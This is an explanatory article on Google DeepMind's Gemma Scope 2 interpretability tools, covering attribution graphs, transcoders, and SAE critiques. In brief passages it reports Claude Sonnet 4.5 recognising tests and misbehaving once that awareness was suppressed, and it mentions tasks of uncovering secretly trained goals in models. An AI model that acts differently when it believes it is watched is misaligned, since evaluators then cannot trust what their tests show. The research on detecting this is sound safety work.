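A latent that changes a model's behaviour is one step in a computation. Researchers can find the steps before and after it by drawing an attribution graph with Ameisen and colleagues' method. Their running example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their model completed with "DAG".

**A transcoder replaces each MLP.** The transcoder predicts the MLP's output imperfectly, so the method adds an error term, which is the real MLP output minus the transcoder's output on that prompt. With the error terms, the replacement model gives exactly the same final output as the original. Without them, the largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in only about half of a set of test prompts. The error terms appear in the graph as nodes with no inputs, and they show how much of the answer the latents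 leave unexplained.

The method freezes the attention patterns (how much each token attends to the others) and the numbers that the model uses to rescale its activations. This makes every direct connection between latents linear for this prompt.

An edge in the graph is the source latent's activation times the weight of its connection to the target latent. The weight depends on how well the source's decoder direction matches the target's encoder direction, summed over all the linear routes between them. For example, if the source has an activation of 4 and the weight is 0.5, it adds 2 to the target's score. With no other inputs, the target passes its threshold of 1.5 and activates at a strength of 2. If a second latent contributed −1, the target's score would be 1 and it would stay off. The graph includes only active latents, so it would leave out the target and could not show directly what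 kept it from activating.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the software prunes the graph, keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning typically removed about 90% of the nodes and reduced the explained share of the behaviour by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remained.

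**Grouping the latents.** Three latents responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for this prompt, so the researchers merged them into one group. The simplified graph has a path from each of the three words to latents that promote its first letter, and from there to "DAG". The researchers grouped the latents by hand because no automatic method worked well enough. Manual grouping could produce a neat explanation that the full graph does not support.

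**Testing the graph in the original model** is essential because the replacement may reach the right answer by a different route. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of a group's activations, the later groups mostly changed as the graph predicted. For 36 + 59, suppressing the latents for the final digit 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. But suppressing those for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected if the model had added 6 and 6.

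*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* is a good example of this last step. In its main example, a Qwen-3 model writes "an" because it is about to write "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen set the "accountant" latents to zero on prompts where a model succeeded, which made "an" less likely. Where a model failed, they multiplied such latents by five, which made "an" more likely. Multiplying random latents did not help.

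Because attention is frozen in all of these graphs, they show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has almost no influence, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends. Their interventions also kept attention fixed, so they could not detect such an effect.

### Transcoders or a CLT?

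McDougall and colleagues compared graphs built with single-layer transcoders and with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on Gemma 3 1B IT. They ranked the latents in each graph by influence and counted how many were needed to reach a given share of the total. The CLT needed fewer, and skip connections reduced the number for both. The published plot covers only one prompt, another unfinished acronym, although the team says CLTs generally gave sparser graphs. Sparser graphs are easier to read, but the comparison does not show that they match the original model's computation more closely.

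Only users of the 270M and 1B models have this choice, and the tracing software limits it further. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making the graphs, with a viewer on Neuronpedia. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page lists single-layer transcoders for all sizes of Gemma 3, both PT and IT, but no Gemma 3 CLTs. Gemma 3 also requires an experimental mode that is slower and uses more memory. By default, the software keeps at most 7,500 latents. A 20-token prompt activates more than that in the 27B model, even at the lowest L0. The PyPI package comes from a copy of the project, so installing the library from its developers' own repository is safer.

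### Studies that used the release

The most detailed circuit work with Gemma Scope 2 so far examines how a model detects tampering with its own activations. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added the direction for a concept, such as bread, to layer 37 of Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. It sometimes said yes, and with the standard prompt it never said yes when they had added nothing.

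Using the transcoders, the researchers found 200 latents that pushed the answer most strongly towards "No". These were usually active by default and became weaker after an injection. Returning them to their normal values during an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their weakened values into a run without an injection made the model report one up to 25.1% of the time. The 200 latents that pushed most strongly towards "Yes" looked just as important by the same attribution score, but changing them had almost no effect. If the researchers had relied on attribution alone, they could easily have based half of their explanation on latents that did not matter.

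Earlier latents suppress the most important "No" latent, at layer 45, and removing them roughly doubled its activation. Hundreds of thousands of latents were candidates for this suppressing role, each with a small effect, so this part of the mechanism does not reduce to a circuit small enough for a person to read.

In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots that store facts between conversations. The model does three jobs in the memory system. Write extracts facts, Manage decides whether to add, update or delete them, and Read answers questions from them. The main experiments used Qwen-3, and the team repeated them on Gemma 3 1B and 4B with 16k-wide transcoders from Gemma Scope 2. For each job, they traced 200 prompts the model had handled correctly and took the ten latents that recurred most. They then zeroed those latents on held-out prompts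 and measured how much more this changed the probability of the model's answer than zeroing random latents from the same layers.

In the 1B model, this gap was 0.27 for Manage but only 0.06 for Write and 0.05 for Read. In the 4B model, the gaps were 0.41, 0.29 and 0.33. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models develop a mechanism for managing memories before they can reliably extract or use the facts. This order appeared in two model families, which supports their conclusion, but a small gap can also mean that the mechanism is spread over more than ten latents. In Qwen-3 8B, the Write gap rose from 0.224 to 0.358 when the team zeroed 100 latents instead of 10. Steering had erratic effects. In Qwen-3 4B, multiplying the Write and Read latents by five cut fact recall from 84% to 22%, while multiplying them by ten raised it to 87%.

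SAEs can also help compare a model before and after further training. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* trained copies of Gemma 3 1B IT on four tasks and passed the old and new activations through the same SAEs. After training on 2,000 logic examples, the activations at layer 22 still pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.960 (1 means identical directions), but the similarity of the latents was only 0.557. The paper takes this as evidence of substantial changes that don't show up in the raw activations.

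However, thresholds alone can produce much of such a drop. In the toy SAE, (3, 4) activates only the tax-law latent, while (3, 4.3) also pushes the French latent just over its threshold of 4.2. The two activations have a cosine similarity above 0.999, but the cosine similarity between their latents is only 0.77. A fairer test would compare the effect of training with the effect of a random change of the same size.

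The study's claim about safety training is weaker still. It reports that training a model to refuse harmful requests altered 30 latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, a pattern seen in none of the other tasks. But the method lists ten latents for each direction of change it flags as unusual, so these totals only mean that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

All three studies used text, and DeepMind trained the dictionaries only on text. Gemma 3 4B also accepts images, so the released latents may describe image tokens poorly. To study how that model combines images and text, Yang, Xiong and colleagues trained their own transcoders on 144,000 text samples and 216,000 images with captions or questions (*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, 2026).

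## DeepMind's doubts and what independent tests found

In March 2025, nine months before Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, its interpretability team announced that it was putting less effort into SAE research. The team had tested SAEs from the first Gemma Scope on a practical task and found that a much simpler method did better.

### The March 2025 experiment

Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B IT. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model would refuse. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests and ordinary instructions from two public datasets. Another 3,850 examples came from different datasets and included jailbreaks that did not appear in training. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to repeat dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

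The simpler method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds the results. The team scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training examples and about 0.999 on the examples from different datasets.

The SAE probes, which could use only a few latents, did worse on unfamiliar prompts than the linear probe. The team had expected them to do better, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. A probe with a single latent could not fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 latents could, and it also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the other datasets. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chats closed only about half of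 the gap to the linear probe.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' full reconstructions. On familiar kinds of prompts, these probes scored only 0.002 lower than probes on the real activations. On datasets of unfamiliar prompts, they scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with a fine-tuned SAE. The reconstructions had therefore lost information that mattered mainly for these prompts.

Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations and guess that more than one applies. The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case a probe limited to a few latents would do badly even with a perfect SAE. The SAEs may also have distorted the relevant concepts or missed some, which better training might fix. Or the SAEs may represent accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones, so limiting a probe to a few latents wouldn't keep it from relying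 on the accidental ones.

SAEs did help the team find misleading clues in its data. In an early version of the experiment, the team found a latent for question marks that separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and similar clues, which probably helped the linear probe too. However, Smith and colleagues note that other researchers had found such clues without an SAE, by reading the text that a linear probe responds to most strongly.

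The team says this experiment alone would not have changed its plans. Other groups had reported similarly disappointing results with probing, steering, and removing knowledge from models, and most of the successes were in narrow or artificial settings. The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them. It still planned to use them, especially to investigate puzzling model behaviour, and saw Matryoshka training as a hopeful sign that researchers could fix some of the flaws in SAEs.

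### Whether the test was fair

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, a hypothesis that isn't about SAEs. He would prefer a test in which a person reads the latents and decides which ones the probe may use.

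Marks also questioned what it means when a simple baseline beats an SAE. He does not count a linear probe as interpretability if researchers use it only to classify prompts and never study its direction. When such a probe beats an SAE, he takes it as evidence that the task needs less interpretability than people thought, which counts against the whole field. One of his own successes had this problem. He and his colleagues had used latents to remove gender bias from a classifier without any data labelled by gender, but deleting gendered words also worked well.

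His objection is convincing for the probes that used only a few latents. It does not explain the loss with full reconstructions, because those probes could use every number in the reconstruction. The team replied that its decision rested on several failed tasks and on known flaws such as absorption. The team also thought the size of the gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

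Another commenter pointed out that the model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the one in the datasets. An SAE that captured the model's concept would then score worse while describing the model more accurately. The commenter suggested testing whether latents predict the model's behavior, such as refusals.

### Why DeepMind released the tools anyway

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) sets out the team's later view that SAEs are good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but that researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset for it.

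The team's example of a discovery comes from a project on hallucination, where they came across latents that activate on a name depending on whether the model has learned facts about it. Steering with these latents could make the model output a made-up answer or "I don't know" in response to a simple question.

The team cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a case where researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. The model showed no misaligned behaviour, but it was very good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found the difference in activations between a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted that direction while the model ran. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAEs did not beat this simple method, although researchers had hoped they would find cleaner directions for such concepts.

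The team regrets spending much of 2024 making reconstructions more accurate at a given L0 without knowing how accurate they needed to be. It now wants researchers to measure progress with tasks that stand in for a real safety goal. It expects its conclusions about SAEs to apply to transcoders and crosscoders, so its doubts cover every type of dictionary in Gemma Scope 2.

Later that month, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledged this change of priorities but said "we still hope these will serve as a useful tool for the community". The team had cut back on research into improving SAEs but still saw a use for existing ones. Training accounts for much of the resources a dictionary requires, and because DeepMind had already done it, others could try the dictionaries with far fewer resources. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with methods that need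 few resources, and it counts attribution graphs among the standard tools for anyone who already has trained transcoders.

Some researchers object to judging interpretability by its performance on tasks. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He argues that such understanding makes it much easier to find out what a network is actually doing, and that researchers are already finding simpler and more faithful circuits. A commenter on DeepMind's post wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world.

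Google DeepMind accepts that open-ended research might produce bigger breakthroughs, but thinks too many interpretability researchers already prefer it. Its tasks can also test whether researchers understand a model. In one, they try to discover a goal that others have secretly trained into the model. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how long a line of research should continue before it has to pass a test like this.

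### SAEs with partly random directions

The usual measures of SAE quality have problems too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared trained SAEs with versions in which they had fixed some of the weights at random values or kept them close to those values. They trained all the SAEs themselves, on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and did not test Gemma Scope 2 or any transcoders.

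In the most successful restricted version, each latent's decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This version explained 79% of the variance in activations, compared with 85% for the ordinary SAE. Its interpretability score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE and 0.5 for guessing. It was nearly as good at detecting concepts with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and slightly better at editing facts, such as which country a city is in (0.73 against 0.72).

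These directions were only partly random, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to something it has learned. In Gemma 2 2B, where an activation has 2,304 numbers, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the decoder directions completely, the SAEs did much worse, explaining 58% of the variance and scoring about 0.6 on editing facts. The study shows that good scores on these measures are weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses, but it doesn't show that trained SAEs are no better than random ones.

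A test on artificial data supports this more directly. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most common. Gemma Scope 2 uses both techniques. The percentages may not apply to real activations, which have a different structure, but missing rare directions matters because capturing rare concepts is a large part of the reason for training a very wide dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not judging SAEs themselves.

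### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski's October 2026 study found that many transcoder latents are near-copies of neurons. The transcoders they tested included six from Gemma Scope 2, all for the pretrained models.

To identify the copies, they first had to work out which input each neuron responds to. A neuron in Gemma 3 computes two scores from the MLP's input, a gate score g and a second score u, and combines them:

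a = GELU(g) × u

GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If we write the input as (g, u), then (3, 3) gives about 9, (3, −3) gives about −9, and (3, 0) gives 0. The neuron responds most strongly along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with opposite signs, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat it as two units. They call a latent a "neuron feature" if its encoder direction closely matches one of these two directions and its decoder direction closely matches the same neuron's output direction. A close match means a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis.

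Their most striking figures for the near-copies' share of latent activity come from one layer in each model and use the looser cutoff. The table compares them with averages over many layers at the stricter cutoff. All the figures are for 262k-wide transcoders with a low L0.

| Gemma 3 size | One layer, two-thirds of the way through (above 0.6) | Second half of the layers (above 0.7) | First half of the layers (above 0.7) |
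|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 57.9% | 48% | 27% |
| 4B | 63.8% | 53% | 22% |
| 12B | 73.7% | 43% | 12% |
| 27B | 82.8% | 55% | 22% |

By either measure, near-copies make up roughly half or more of the activity in later layers, but the steady increase with model size does not appear in the averages.

The 27B transcoder also has many duplicates. At the layer in the first column, it has about 97,000 near-copies, but the MLP has only 21,504 neurons, or 43,008 units if each neuron counts twice. That is an average of more than two latents per unit.

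Near-copies also account for most of a transcoder's resemblance to the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how a small change to each input number would change each output number in the MLP and in the transcoder. In the 4B model, the two sets of results had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Near-copies alone gave the same similarity, while all other latents together gave about 0.05. This matters for attribution graphs because their edges depend on how a transcoder turns inputs into outputs. The test covers only very small changes, so it doesn't show what happens when a researcher switches a latent off.

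Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained their own transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B to check whether the same latents appear when training starts from different random weights. With TopK training, only about 22,000 of a million latents reappeared in a second run, and about half of these were near-copies of neurons. They conclude that most of the latents that transcoders learn reliably are copies of neurons.

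That conclusion doesn't hold for their JumpReLU transcoders, which use the same activation function as Gemma Scope 2. In the transcoders with 262k latents, about 67,000 latents reappeared, but only 13,000 latents in total were near-copies of neurons. So at least 54,000 reappeared without copying a neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge they can't yet explain these. Researchers could use the repeat training runs in Gemma Scope 2 to look for such latents there.

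### Where transcoders still win

Transcoders reconstruct an MLP's output more accurately than a small selection of its most active neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, such a selection did worse than always predicting the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear correction for the neurons' combined output. The corrected neurons still reconstructed the output less accurately than transcoders, but they kept the model's predictions closer to the original. The comparison favours neurons somewhat, because the correction was trained partly on the model's predictions, while most of Gemma Scope 2's transcoders were trained only to reconstruct the output.

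Gemma Scope 2's transcoders also gave more complete attribution graphs when each token had 10 to 100 active units. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this with the replacement score, the share of a graph's influence that passes through latents or neurons instead of error terms. Their own TopK transcoders did not have this advantage.

Transcoders also do well on narrow concepts such as two-word phrases. On a broader set of 113 classification tasks, though, the best single neuron in Gemma 3 4B beat the best single latent 70 times and lost 18 times. This is weaker evidence for neurons than it seems, because a neuron can help to classify text without representing the concept. In the test on two-word phrases, probes built on neurons scored 0.988 on average, yet the text that activated those neurons most strongly almost never contained the phrase.

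One of the study's recommendations conflicts with DeepMind's advice on tracing circuits. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with fewer than four times as many latents as the MLP has neurons. The 16k width that DeepMind suggests for saving compute is below this threshold in every Gemma 3 model from 1B up, and in the 27B model it is less than the number of MLP neurons. Researchers who have enough compute for the 262k width should probably use it for circuits, at least in the later layers.

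### The case for studying neurons directly

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, go further in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026) and argue that researchers can study neurons without training a dictionary. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations from a Qwen model, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role in the model's computation or one role far more important than the others.

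They also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and describe what each one does. Another model used these descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time. This is fairly easy because a description only has to identify the general topic. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values with the simulated ones repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most this method could repair.

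These results may not carry over to Gemma 3. The Qwen model is a mixture of experts, which has many separate groups of neurons in each layer and uses only a few groups for each token. A closely related Qwen model has 131,584 neurons per layer, about six times as many as Gemma 3 27B, so each neuron may be able to specialise more. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's phrase test, neurons in a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 matched the phrase 20.1% of the time, while those in Gemma 3 4B almost never did. For Gemma 3, neurons are best used as a comparison for a transcoder, since they need no extra training. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend taking about 64 of the most active neurons per token and counting positive and negative activations separately.

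### How researchers received the release

Gemma Scope 2 itself has received little public comment. InfoQ quoted one Reddit user who expected the technique to help monitor the reasoning of more intelligent AI in the future, but thought that for now it was most useful for changing a model's capabilities. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, readers gave the announcement 94 points and Gao's defence of ambitious interpretability 168. These scores reflect interest in the posts more than a judgement of the tools.

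Adoption by outside researchers is better evidence of the release's value. They have used the tools to study introspection and memory, check latent labels across languages, and compare transcoders with neurons.

Much of the criticism concerns SAEs in general rather than Gemma Scope 2. DeepMind's March 2025 experiment used the previous generation, Korznikov and colleagues trained their own SAEs, and Tigges and colleagues studied a different model family. Shabalin and Piotrowski criticise Gemma Scope 2 itself, but only its transcoders, not the residual-stream SAEs that DeepMind recommends for finding and steering behaviours.
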